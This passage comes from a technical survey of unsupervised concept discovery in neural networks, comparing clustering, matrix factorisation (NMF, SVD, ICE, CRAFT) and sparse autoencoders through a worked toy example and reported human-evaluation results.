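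In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues present a more recent method, HU-MCD. It replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained model that outlines objects and parts in almost any photograph. To avoid the grey surround, HU-MCD passes the whole image into the network with a mask and, after the first layer, discards activations that depend only on pixels outside the segment. The segment keeps its size and position, and the network processes something close to an irregularly shaped image.

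HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. It also groups segments by a different kind of similarity, putting them together if their activation vectors lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. A concept is then a set of several directions, as in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), which HU-MCD builds on.

In a test, 41 people matched the highlighted part of each image to one of five concepts from the same class. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

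| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---:|---:|
| HU-MCD | 70.24% | 67.12% |
| ACE | 42.93% | 45.66% |
| MCD | 31.22% | 50.34% |

ACE does far worse here than in its own intruder test, probably because telling apart five concepts of one class is harder than spotting an odd image. MCD has the largest gap between the two columns. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts were often recognisable individually but too similar to each other.

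The improvement over ACE is large, but the study compared whole methods, so we can't tell how much is due to the masking and how much to the new clustering. Much of it may come from clean outlines. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM with making the concepts easier to distinguish, because SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn or corrected. Nobody labels the concepts, but human judgements about what counts as an object still help determine which concepts the method can find. *ConceptScope* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that HU-MCD finds "airplane" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft.

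### Clustering the filters

ACE can also miss a concept because the chosen images don't contain it. Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) make this objection in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* and cluster the filters instead. They hope to cover the network's knowledge more completely, since every filter ends up in some group. According to *Neural Activation Constellations* (2015), Xiao and colleagues had earlier clustered the channels of a late convolutional layer and used the groups to locate objects and their parts.

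The method of Rodrigues and colleagues is called MAGE. It cuts each image into square patches, feeds them to the network one by one, and records which patch produces the strongest response in each channel of the last convolutional layer. For channel k and N images, the coordinates of these patches form a list

r(k) = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N),

and MAGE clusters the lists. If two channels respond most strongly to the dog's muzzle in picture after picture, their lists are nearly the same and they join the same group. To show what a group responds to, a second procedure covers parts of an image and measures how far the image's position changes relative to other images of the concept.

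Comparing positions lets a channel with generally high activations match one with low activations. But the list records a position for every image, even those the channel barely responds to, so images without the concept add noise. Nearness in the image can also be misleading. An eye and an ear are close together on most cats, so MAGE could easily group their detectors. Rodrigues and colleagues might not consider this a mistake, because they define concepts as combinations of features that occur near each other.

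Polysemantic units are a more basic problem. If we compare the columns of the toy layer's activation matrix by cosine similarity, channel 1 (cats) and channel 3 (cars) have a similarity of 0.44, while channel 2 has 0.85 with each of them. To cluster the filters into two groups, we therefore have to assign channel 2 arbitrarily, just as we do with P5 when clustering the patches. This would happen often in a real network with many units like GoogLeNet's unit 55.

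Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoid the forced choice by giving every unit a score for every group. They do the same for images and pixels. Let the matrix Aⱼ hold the responses of layer j, here with one row per unit and one column per image, and let Dᵢ hold the values of colour channel i, with one row per pixel. They look for matrices without negative entries such that

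Aⱼ ≈ OⱼF and Dᵢ ≈ PᵢF.

The same matrix F appears in all the approximations. Each row of F represents a group and records how strongly each image belongs to it. Oⱼ records the same for units, and Pᵢ for pixels. A unit that responds to both cats and cars can have a high score in two columns of Oⱼ. The paper describes this as clustering, but strictly it is a factorisation.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, each group was named after the broad category, such as large carnivores, whose images scored highest in it. The sets of units belonging to different groups overlapped less in deeper layers. The pixel scores, Pᵢ, are probably less informative, because there is one score for each position in the frame, so a concept that appears in different places will be blurred over all of them.

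### Splitting one polysemantic unit

These methods all group material from a whole layer, but O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from a single unit and try to separate the things it responds to. They use a late layer of Inception V3 with 2,048 channels and average each channel over all positions. For the chosen unit, they take the 100 images that activate it most strongly and compare them by the responses of all the channels, because the unit's own response doesn't distinguish between its concepts.

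They first use agglomerative clustering to set the number of clusters. It starts with each image in its own group and merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a set threshold. They then use k-means to form that number of clusters. After removing outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images, they average the activation vectors in each remaining cluster to get a direction in activation space.

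For unit 35, the method found one cluster of apples and one of sports scenes. Feature visualisation of the unit itself gave an image that made no sense to people. The apple direction produced round shapes with a dent for the stem, and the sports direction produced large green areas like playing fields. Visualising directions solves the problem of a badly chosen unit because each image shows one thing. But the clean-up removed 48 of the 100 images, including three with a net-like pattern whose cluster was too small to keep. The directions therefore describe the unit's two main uses rather than everything that activates it, and uses that activate it less strongly never reach the top 100.

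The number of concepts found in a unit also depends partly on the threshold. Unit 1, which responds to underwater scenes, split into scuba divers and general underwater views at the standard threshold, but the two merged again at a higher one. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously in activation space. They found that most units they examined were polysemantic to some degree, but this also depends on the threshold, because a low enough threshold would split almost any unit.

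Eight people, three of them experts, took part in a test of the resulting directions. They found the intruder in all four questions and agreed with a suggested label 97 per cent of the time. Agreeing with a label is easier than thinking of one, so this agreement is weaker evidence than ACE's one-word descriptions.

### K-means on a language model

Researchers have usually decomposed language model activations with sparse autoencoders rather than clustering them. A 2026 experiment tested how well a simpler method, k-means, would work on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used nearly 25 million activation vectors, one per token, from 50,000 documents. The experiment centred the vectors on their average, scaled them to length 1 and formed 64 clusters from a sample of a million. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two then produced 2,048 clusters.

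Even the first 64 clusters often had a clear theme, such as verbs, place names or biomedical terms. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract things. The verb cluster did not divide sensibly, and forms such as "is" and "was" appeared on both sides.

To measure coherence, another language model was given two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. The model identified the real cluster about 97 per cent of the time, but only about 79 per cent for the latents of a sparse autoencoder (the entries of its dictionary).

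The example pools in this experiment were very unequal, as its author points out. At the first level, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the top 20 were the best 0.01 per cent. Each of the autoencoder's 65,536 latents had about 39 candidates, so the top 20 were about half the pool, and many of them activated the latent only weakly. A fair comparison would give both methods pools of similar size. The near-perfect score for only 64 clusters also suggests that the test is easy for broad categories. Twenty verbs are easy to tell from twenty mixed tokens, but "verb" is not a very informative description of what the model represents.

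The experiment also replaced the activation vector of a prompt's last token with one pointing towards a cluster's centre. After the words "import java", this made the model continue as though the last word had been "org", which also often follows "import" in code. Two such examples show that a cluster's centre can influence the output, but they are too few to establish how often it does.

### Exemplar Partitioning

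K-means requires a number of clusters in advance and goes through the data repeatedly. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses a method that needs neither. Each cluster, or *region*, has a fixed *exemplar*, an activation vector that the model actually produced:

1. Take a sample of activation vectors and calculate a centre μ from them.
2. Subtract the centre from each activation vector a and scale the result to length 1, so that φ(a) = (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖.
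3. Measure the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs in the sample. Set the threshold θ at a low percentile of these distances, for example the first.
4. Go through new activation vectors in a stream. If the nearest exemplar is within θ, the vector joins that region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region.
5. Stop when a full batch, typically 16,384 vectors, adds no new region.

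Rumbelow also stores the average of each region's members, but does not use it to assign new members. In trials with moving averages as centres, a few regions drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the data. Fixed exemplars prevent this. They also let researchers compare regions across models, because each exemplar comes from a known prompt.

The user no longer sets the number of regions, but the threshold still largely determines it. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model, a threshold at the first percentile gave 5,796 regions and one at the eighth gave 226.

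The order in which patches arrive also affects the regions. For the five toy patches without centring, the cosine distance is 0.5 between a cat and a car and 0.134 between P5 and either of them. With θ = 0.2, if P1 and P3 arrive first, they become exemplars for cats and cars, and P5 later joins one of them. If P5 arrives first, it becomes an exemplar and every other patch is close enough to join it, so there is only one region.

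Rumbelow does not claim to remove this dependence, but offers a way to predict which regions it affects:

D = log₁₀(|C|·c²)

|C| is the number of members, and c is the length of their average, which is 1 if they all point the same way. Five runs with shuffled data gave a rank correlation of about 0.68 between D and a region's stability. Regions in the top fifth had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts in other runs, against 0.59 to 0.62 in the bottom fifth. Large, compact regions are therefore fairly reproducible, while a researcher should be cautious about naming the others.

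#### Detecting named concepts

AxBench is a benchmark of 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each one, it supplies 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Exemplar Partitioning builds its regions without labels, but the test uses labels to choose among them. For each concept, Rumbelow tried every region on the labelled training texts, kept the one that separated them best, and applied it to the test texts. The best sparse autoencoder baseline selected its latents the same way.

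| Method | Use of labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Linear probe | To fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region averages | To select a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | To fit a classifier | 0.931 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best latent | To select a latent | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars | To select a region | 0.832 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent paired with the concept in advance | None in the test | 0.755 |

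The clustering method thus beat the best sparse autoencoder baseline, using roughly a thousandth of the text to build its dictionary. It did so even though AxBench's concepts come from descriptions of that autoencoder's own latents. But the margin of 0.026 is modest, and the clustering score of 0.937 is the best of ten configurations that Rumbelow tried. Using labels to select a latent raised the autoencoder's score by 0.156, six times the difference between the two methods. A classifier that only counts words also scored 0.931, so detecting many of these concepts takes little understanding of the text.

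The test therefore shows that someone with labelled texts can usually find a region that matches a given concept, but not that a person could look at a region and name its concept, as unsupervised discovery ultimately requires. The exemplars also did much worse than the averages at the same threshold, although they are the part of the method traceable to a real piece of text.

Assigning each activation vector to a single region loses some information. Rumbelow measured the loss by training simple classifiers on the regions, which reached up to 90.5 per cent of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations. One can also list an activation vector's distances to several exemplars instead of only the nearest. Rumbelow warns that this is still not a decomposition, because being close to A and to B is not the same as being A plus B. For P5, the list would contain 0.134 for cats and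 0.134 for cars, but these distances would not show that the row is exactly twice the cat direction plus twice the car direction.

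## Grouping by factorising the activation matrix

A factorisation can record that P5, the cat on a car, is a sum of two concepts, because it rebuilds every row of the activation matrix as a weighted sum of a few shared directions:

A ≈ ZD

The K rows of D are the directions, and together they form the *dictionary*. Each row of Z is a *code* that lists the weight of each direction. The computer adjusts Z and D to minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and ZD.

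### One equation, three sets of constraints

Minimising this error doesn't settle which directions to use. If R is any invertible K × K matrix, then ZR and R⁻¹D have the same product as Z and D, but they describe the data with different directions. A method therefore has to add constraints. Both *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* and Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, compare methods by the constraints they add:

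| Method | Codes Z | Dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1 in each row, otherwise zeros | Any directions |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Any numbers | Perpendicular directions of length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers | No negative numbers |

In k-means, the single 1 selects one row of D, so the method replaces every activation vector with the centre of its cluster. SVD finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the squared values in A, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remainder, and so on. In the toy layer, the squared values add up to 44. The direction (1, 2, 1) accounts for 39 of this and (1, 0, −1) for the other 5, leaving aside the scaling to length 1. These directions are the sum and the difference of the cat and car directions, so SVD has found "cat plus car" and "cat minus car".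 NMF finds (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the cat and car directions themselves. The codes are as follows:

| Patch | SVD: cat plus car | SVD: cat minus car | NMF: cat | NMF: car |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P1, cat face | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| P2, faint cat face | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| P3, car body | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| P4, faint car body | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| P5, cat on a car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both methods rebuild the matrix perfectly, whereas k-means with two clusters leaves an error of 6.5. But the SVD codes are hard to read. A car body is "cat plus car" with "cat minus car" subtracted, and P5 gets a zero for "cat minus car", just as an empty patch would. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) gives this cancelling of positive and negative parts as the reason such factors are hard to interpret. SVD cannot return the cat and car directions here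 because they are 60 degrees apart, and the directions SVD finds must be at right angles.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is closely related to SVD, but it first subtracts the average activation vector (*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, 2024), so its directions describe differences from the average. For the toy layer, PCA happens to find the same two directions as SVD.

#### When NMF finds the right directions

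In the toy layer, any mixture of a cats and b cars has the activation vector (a, a + b, b), which has no negative entries only if a and b are both at least zero. With K = 2, the two NMF directions must therefore lie between "cat" and "car", or on them. Since NMF can only add directions together, it can build the pure cat P1 and the pure car P3 only if its two directions are exactly "cat" and "car", apart from their lengths.

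This argument depends on having patches that show only one thing. Suppose instead that every patch shows both, and the data consist of P5 and two other patches, (3, 4, 1) with more cat and (1, 4, 3) with more car. NMF could then return (3, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 3) as its directions and reconstruct P5 as half of each. The error would be zero, but each direction would mix cat and car.

The result also depends on K, the number of directions. With K = 1, NMF returns "cat plus car". With K = 3, it can add "cat on a car" as a third direction and use it to describe P5. It can also return the three channels themselves, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), again without any error. In any layer without negative activations, NMF can return the individual units once K reaches the number of units. Setting K well below that number prevents this, but it also prevents NMF from finding more concepts than units,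 which would be necessary for a layer in superposition. Sparse autoencoders add a different constraint to deal with that case.

No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best Z and D for NMF efficiently, so programs usually hold one matrix fixed while improving the other, then swap. This leads to a solution that small changes can't improve, and another starting point may lead to a different one. NMF also requires activations that aren't negative, whereas SVD accepts numbers of either sign. Layers that end in a ReLU have no negative activations, but the main data stream of a transformer does. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* sets the negative values to zero, which discards whatever they represent.

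### Object parts from a handful of photographs

Collins and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply NMF to the activations of a trained network. They ran a set of related photographs through VGG-19, stacked the activation vectors from every position in the last convolutional layer, and factorised the resulting matrix. Each column of Z has one number for every position in every photograph. Reshaping the column to match the images gives a heat map for each photograph, showing where the corresponding direction is active.

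For photographs of a gymnast, K = 1 gave a heat map covering most of her body. K = 2 separated her midsection from her limbs, K = 3 separated her arms from her legs, and K = 4 added the beam. The method also found sensible parts in pictures of pyramids and the Taj Mahal, even though neither is an ImageNet class and one set contained only five photographs.

To measure how well the factors match real parts, Collins and colleagues compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines. They used K = 3 for about 140 photographs each of cows and horses and named the factors by looking at five images. The table compares the overlap (intersection over union) with that of a method trained specifically to outline parts.

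| Part | Factorisation | Trained method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cow, head | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Cow, neck and torso | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| Cow, legs | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Horse, head | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| Horse, neck and torso | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Horse, legs | 28.9% | 38.2% |

These are good results for a method that never received a part label, especially for cows. However, the method was given photographs of a single kind of animal, so it only had to find parts within a known class. The user also has to choose K, and the best value was usually between 3 and 5. Higher values sometimes gave divisions that the human annotators had not drawn. For motorbikes, two factors matched "wheel", and the heat maps showed that one covered the top half and the other the bottom half. Another factor, at K = 4, marked the riders, who appear in 60 per cent of the motorbike photographs.

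Overlap was similar for four versions of VGG but distinctly lower for the deeper ResNet-101. The procedure ran on both designs, but the parts it found were worse with ResNet-101.

#### Neuron groups

NMF also groups units, since each row of D lists how much each unit contributes to one direction. A unit can belong to several groups, as in Saini and Papalexakis's method. For example, channel 2 of the toy layer has a weight of 1 in both the cat group and the car group.

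Olah and Satyanarayan used such groups to summarise what a network responds to in an image. They remark in Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that a readout such as "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is not much help even to experts. Their article of the same name therefore paired each unit with a synthetic picture. It also factorised a single image's activations into a few *neuron groups* and made one picture for each group, which is far easier to read than hundreds of pictures of units. But the method factorises each image's activations separately, so the groups describe that image rather than the network's concepts, and a group from one image need not have a counterpart in the next.

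### ICE

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, combined these ideas with ACE. Their method, ICE, finds concepts for a whole class, as ACE does, but factorises activation vectors instead of clustering segments. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), they treated k-means as a special case of factorisation and compared it with PCA and NMF. NMF did best, both in computational tests and in experiments with people. (*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* lists ICE under perpendicular directions, which fits the PCA variant but not the one that Zhang and colleagues recommend.)

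Kůr and colleagues describe how ICE takes the network's last feature maps for images of one class, before the network averages them over all positions and calculates the class scores. ICE stacks the activation vectors from all positions into a matrix and factorises it into a dictionary and codes. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and calculates only the codes, which again form one heat map per concept.

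"Invertible" means one can turn the codes back into activations and pass these through the rest of the network. This gives each concept a definite share of the class score. Suppose the toy layer is the last one and the score for "cat" is channel 1 minus half of channel 3. One unit of the cat direction (1, 1, 0) then adds 1 to the score, and one unit of the car direction (0, 1, 1) subtracts 0.5. P5 contains two of each, so the cat contributes 2 and the car −1. The total, 1, matches the score calculated directly from P5. If the factorisation is only approximate, the contributions add up to the score of the reconstructed activations, which may differ from the network's real score.

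### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) presented *CRAFT*, a method that returns to cutting up the images first. They objected that ICE ties concepts to locations, so that grass at the top of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the bottom. This objection is hard to reconcile with the construction above, in which every position shares one dictionary and the order of the rows makes no difference. ICE could separate the two only if the activation vectors for grass changed with position.

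CRAFT works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the network *assigns* to a class, including its mistakes. Leaving these out would hide some of the biases that an explanation should reveal.
2. Cut random crops from the images and enlarge them to the network's input size. Unlike ACE's segments, crops need no grey surround, and many modern networks have already seen crops during training.
3. Record the activations of each crop in a late layer, averaged over positions, as one row of A.
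4. Factorise A by NMF. The crops with the highest codes for a direction serve to illustrate that candidate concept.

For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet50, the candidate concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The same approach offered an explanation for why a ResNet50 had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling.

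#### Splitting a concept in an earlier layer

A late layer may merge things that a person would keep apart. A classifier only has to separate the classes by its last layer, so the activations of images from the same class tend to become more similar as they approach it. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT selects the 10 per cent of crops with the highest codes for it, records their activations in an earlier layer, and factorises those into sub-concepts. A user can repeat this, so they need not choose a single layer at the start, but someone must still decide which concepts to split.

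#### Importance scores

TCAV judges a concept by the gradient of the class score, which Fel and colleagues consider too noisy, particularly far from the output. CRAFT instead changes the codes and observes the effect. It multiplies every code by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the remaining layers. The importance of concept i is its *total Sobol index*,

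Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the output and Mᵢ is the multiplier for concept i. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed. It includes effects that concept i has only in combination with others.

In the toy example, the cat score for P5 becomes Y = 2M₁ − M₂, with M₁ for the cat and M₂ for the car. The cat term contributes four times as much to the variance as the car term, so the cat has an index of 0.8 and the car 0.2. The car's index is positive even though the car lowers the score, because variance is never negative. A user who wants to know whether a concept raises or lowers a class score needs another measure, such as ICE's contributions.

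Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in order of importance. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's, and rose faster when they added concepts back. Both rankings used the same concepts, so the result is fairly direct evidence for the scoring method, but it doesn't show whether NMF found the right concepts.

#### Heat maps

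Because CRAFT averages over positions, its codes don't show where in the image a concept is, and it has to work this out separately. Methods that trace a class score back to pixels need to know how a small change in each pixel affects the score. To trace a concept, they need the same information about its code. The difficulty is that no simple formula gives the code. It is the solution to a minimisation problem:

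min ‖a − zD‖², with no negative numbers in z

Here a is the image's activation vector and z its code. If the entries of z were allowed to be negative, a formula would give z directly, but the answer would sometimes be wrong. For the activation vector (2, 1, 0), the formula returns 1⅔ cats and −⅓ of a car, while the correct code is 1½ cats and no car. CRAFT uses *implicit differentiation*. The best code satisfies a known set of equations, and differentiating them gives the change in z needed to keep satisfying them when a changes. Backpropagation then relates this change to the pixels. Another method, which needs no derivatives, is to cover parts of the image and recalculate the code each time.

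#### Three tests with people

Fel and colleagues tested whether these explanations are useful by repeating a published experiment. Participants studied images with a network's predictions and explanations of those predictions, then predicted the network's answers for new images. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
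|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best method that highlights important pixels | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the first task, which involved a biased classifier, people with CRAFT's explanations predicted 95.5 per cent of its answers by the last session, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without explanations. Most of this improvement remained without the heat maps. In the leaf task, which is difficult for non-experts, CRAFT was barely ahead of the best pixel method. In the fox task, which used hard cases that the network got wrong, none of the methods helped, and people did worse with concepts than with no explanation. So factorised concepts can be very informative when a network relies on something simple, but people may not be able to use them to anticipate more complicated mistakes. CRAFT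 did better than ACE in all three tasks, but because these were comparisons of whole methods, the gain could come from the crops, the factorisation or the choice of which concepts to show.

A separate survey of 36 experts and 37 other people tested the recursion. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Experts were right 70.2 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 74.8 per cent with the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. The others scored 61.1 and 67.0 per cent, a difference that was just significant. About three quarters of each group said that a crop fitted better with its sub-concept than with the larger concept. This is weaker evidence, because a crop will usually seem to fit better in a narrow group of similar crops than in a broad one.

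### Singular vectors refined by clustering

Graziani and colleagues also begin with a factorisation, but they use SVD and then adjust the directions it produces. They apply SVD to a matrix with one averaged row per image, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how much variation each accounts for. This order may not match how much the directions matter to the network, so the next step ranks them for each class.

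For each image, the method expresses the activation vector and the gradient of the class score in terms of the new directions, then multiplies the two coefficients for each direction. A direction scores highly only if it is active in the image and affects the output. The method averages these products over the images of the class, subtracts the average for all other classes, and divides by the standard deviation for those classes.

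For the cat face P1 and the cat score from before, "cat plus car" gets 0.5 and "cat minus car" gets 1.5, although "cat plus car" accounts for 39 of the 44 in the data. This ranking reverses SVD's order, which is sensible in this case because "cat minus car" separates cats from cars.

The highest-ranked directions may still mix several concepts, so Graziani and colleagues apply O'Mahony and colleagues' clustering to the images with the highest coefficients along each direction. In the toy layer, P5 has the highest coefficient for "cat plus car", followed by P1 and P3 together. Clustering P1 and P3 separates the cat from the car, but the resulting directions are no longer perpendicular.

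#### The police van

In Inception V3, the top direction for the class "police van" responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs. Clustering split it into one direction for the police logo and another for dog fur. A different direction combined babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

Graziani and colleagues attribute the mixture of vans and dogs to superposition. They may be right, but SVD can also produce mixtures without it. The toy layer is not in superposition, and SVD still returns "cat plus car" because its directions must be perpendicular. It is also unclear how the importance ranking applies to the separated concepts. The ranking was for the mixed direction, and dog fur presumably contributes little to recognising a police van.

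Most of the directions from SVD formed only one cluster, whereas single units more often formed several. SVD therefore seems to give a better starting point than single units, though the number of clusters depends on the chosen threshold. In a test, 30 people saw four highlighted images from one concept and one from another, and found the odd one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The test had only ten questions, and most of the concepts concerned quite different kinds of object.

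#### How many architectures?

Graziani and colleagues claim that their framework works across architectures, tasks and types of data. They ran it on Inception V3 and ResNet50, two convolutional image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and on a small fully connected network that predicts reoffending from a table of criminal records. None of these networks was a transformer, and the test with people covered only Inception V3.

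The claim is reasonable in a weaker sense, because the same calculation can run on any activation matrix, including a transformer's. But the experiments don't show that the results for a transformer would be recognisable. Even for the tabular network, the three directions were mixtures of age, number of previous arrests and length of detention, and nobody checked whether people would regard any of them as one concept.

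The method also doesn't match concepts between networks. Graziani and colleagues report that ResNet50 had directions for zebra stripes, fish fins and van logos similar to those in Inception V3, but they established this by comparing pictures.

### Concepts with more than one direction

A single direction can represent only how strongly a concept is present, but some concepts vary in other ways. The orientation of a curve, for example, runs through a full circle, and describing a position on a circle takes at least two numbers. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), the 2023 method that HU-MCD builds on, therefore lets each concept be a *subspace*, the set of all weighted sums of several directions.

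As Kůr and colleagues explain, MCD divides an activation vector into one part per concept. Each part is itself a vector, so its length can represent the strength of the concept and its direction the variety. Whatever lies outside the chosen subspaces goes into a residual part, which MCD counts as an additional concept. The parts then add up exactly to the original vector:

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K + a_residual

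For P5, with the cat and car directions as one-dimensional subspaces, this gives (2, 4, 2) = (2, 2, 0) + (0, 2, 2), with a residual of zero. The decomposition is always exact because the residual includes whatever the concepts leave out, so exactness is not evidence that the named concepts are good. If most of a class score comes from the residual, the concepts explain little of that score. Larger subspaces shrink the residual, but a person then has to interpret a family of directions for each concept instead of one.

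### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

All these methods try to rebuild the activations accurately. Kůr and colleagues proved in 2026 what this accuracy implies for the network's outputs. Let h(x) be the activations for an input x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the output is f(x) = g(h(x)). They define three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The **reconstruction error** measures how far the rebuilt activations are from h(x).
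- The **fidelity error** measures how far the output moves when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.
- The **completeness error** is the smallest error with which *any* function could predict f(x) from the codes alone.

They then show that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The left-hand inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and applying g is one way of predicting the output from the codes, and the best way can't be worse. The right-hand one needs an assumption, that g is *Lipschitz continuous*. This means that some constant L limits how much g can magnify a difference between two activation vectors:

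‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

In the toy layer, g is the cat score, which is channel 1 minus half of channel 3. L is the length of (1, 0, −0.5), or about 1.12. For k-means with two clusters, the reconstruction error is √(6.5/5) ≈ 1.14, so the fidelity error can be at most 1.27. It is actually 1.07. The completeness error is also 1.07, because the codes only identify the cluster, and the rebuilt score is already the best guess for each cluster. For both SVD and NMF, all three errors are zero.

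Any stack of linear and ReLU layers meets the Lipschitz assumption. But multiplying the Lipschitz constants of many layers can give a very large L, so the guarantee may be of little use for early layers. Kůr and colleagues tested the guarantee near the output of a ResNet-50, where the remaining calculation is linear and they could determine L exactly. With 5, 25 or 50 concepts from PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder, the fidelity error just before the final layer was about a quarter of the guaranteed limit. One step earlier, before the network averages over positions, it was about a tenth. Prediction functions fitted directly to the codes reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent, so little useful information in the codes had gone unused.

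Schrodi and colleagues showed how much information such codes can keep. They extracted 3,000 concepts from a ResNet-50 by NMF and trained a new classifier whose only inputs were the similarities between an image's activations and each concept. It classified 79.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.9 per cent for the original network. It used an average of 21 concepts per image, few enough to make individual predictions easier to inspect. But there were more concepts than units in the layer (2,048), so the classifier could have been accurate even if the concepts meant nothing to people.

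Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately. For example, a random rotation of the units gives zero for all three errors because it can be undone exactly, but the rotated units matched far fewer concepts in Bau and colleagues' experiment. MCD is also exact once it includes the residual, but people in Grobrügge and colleagues' study could seldom tell its concepts apart.

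## Sparse dictionaries and the regrouping of their features

If NMF is given as many directions as the layer has units, it can return the units themselves, so it is a poor fit for a layer in superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead represents each activation vector with only a few dictionary entries. This lets the dictionary be many times larger than the layer without making the task trivial.

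### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE is a small network with a single hidden layer that learns from the activations of the network under study. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, use a common version. An encoder turns an activation vector a into a code z, and a decoder turns the code into an approximation â of the original:

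z = TopK(ReLU((a − b)W))

â = zD + b

W holds the encoder's weights, b is a bias, and the rows of D are the dictionary entries. Each entry has one number in the code, called its activation, and the entry and its activation together form a *latent*. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖².

The older version has no TopK step and adds a penalty to the loss instead:

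loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

A larger λ favours codes with fewer and smaller entries. The rows of D need a fixed length, usually 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by pairing tiny codes with very long rows. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. If reconstructing a cat exactly requires an activation of 2.83 and λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at 2.78. TopK avoids this shrinkage, but it allows the same number of latents for a patch of plain sky as for a crowded street.

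In the toy layer, the unit-length cat and car directions are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). An encoder can multiply channel 1 by 1.41 to get the cat feature and channel 3 by 1.41 to get the car feature. The code is then (2.83, 0) for P1 and (2.83, 2.83) for P5. The encoder doesn't use channel 2, because both cats and cars activate it, but both decoder directions include it.

Suppose the layer also represents dogs as (1, 0, 1) and trees as (1, 1, 1). Each of the three channels then responds to three of the four concepts. The row (2, 2, 2) could be a tree at strength 2, or a cat, a car and a dog at strength 1 each. Both descriptions rebuild the row exactly, but the tree uses one entry with an activation of 3.46, while the other uses three entries with activations totalling 4.24. The penalty is therefore lower for the tree, and TopK also selects the tree if K is 1 or 2. In this way, an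 SAE with four entries can give each concept its own latent even though every channel is polysemantic. This works only if the concepts seldom occur together, because a patch that really contained a cat, a car and a dog would also produce the code for a tree.

### From language models to GoogLeNet

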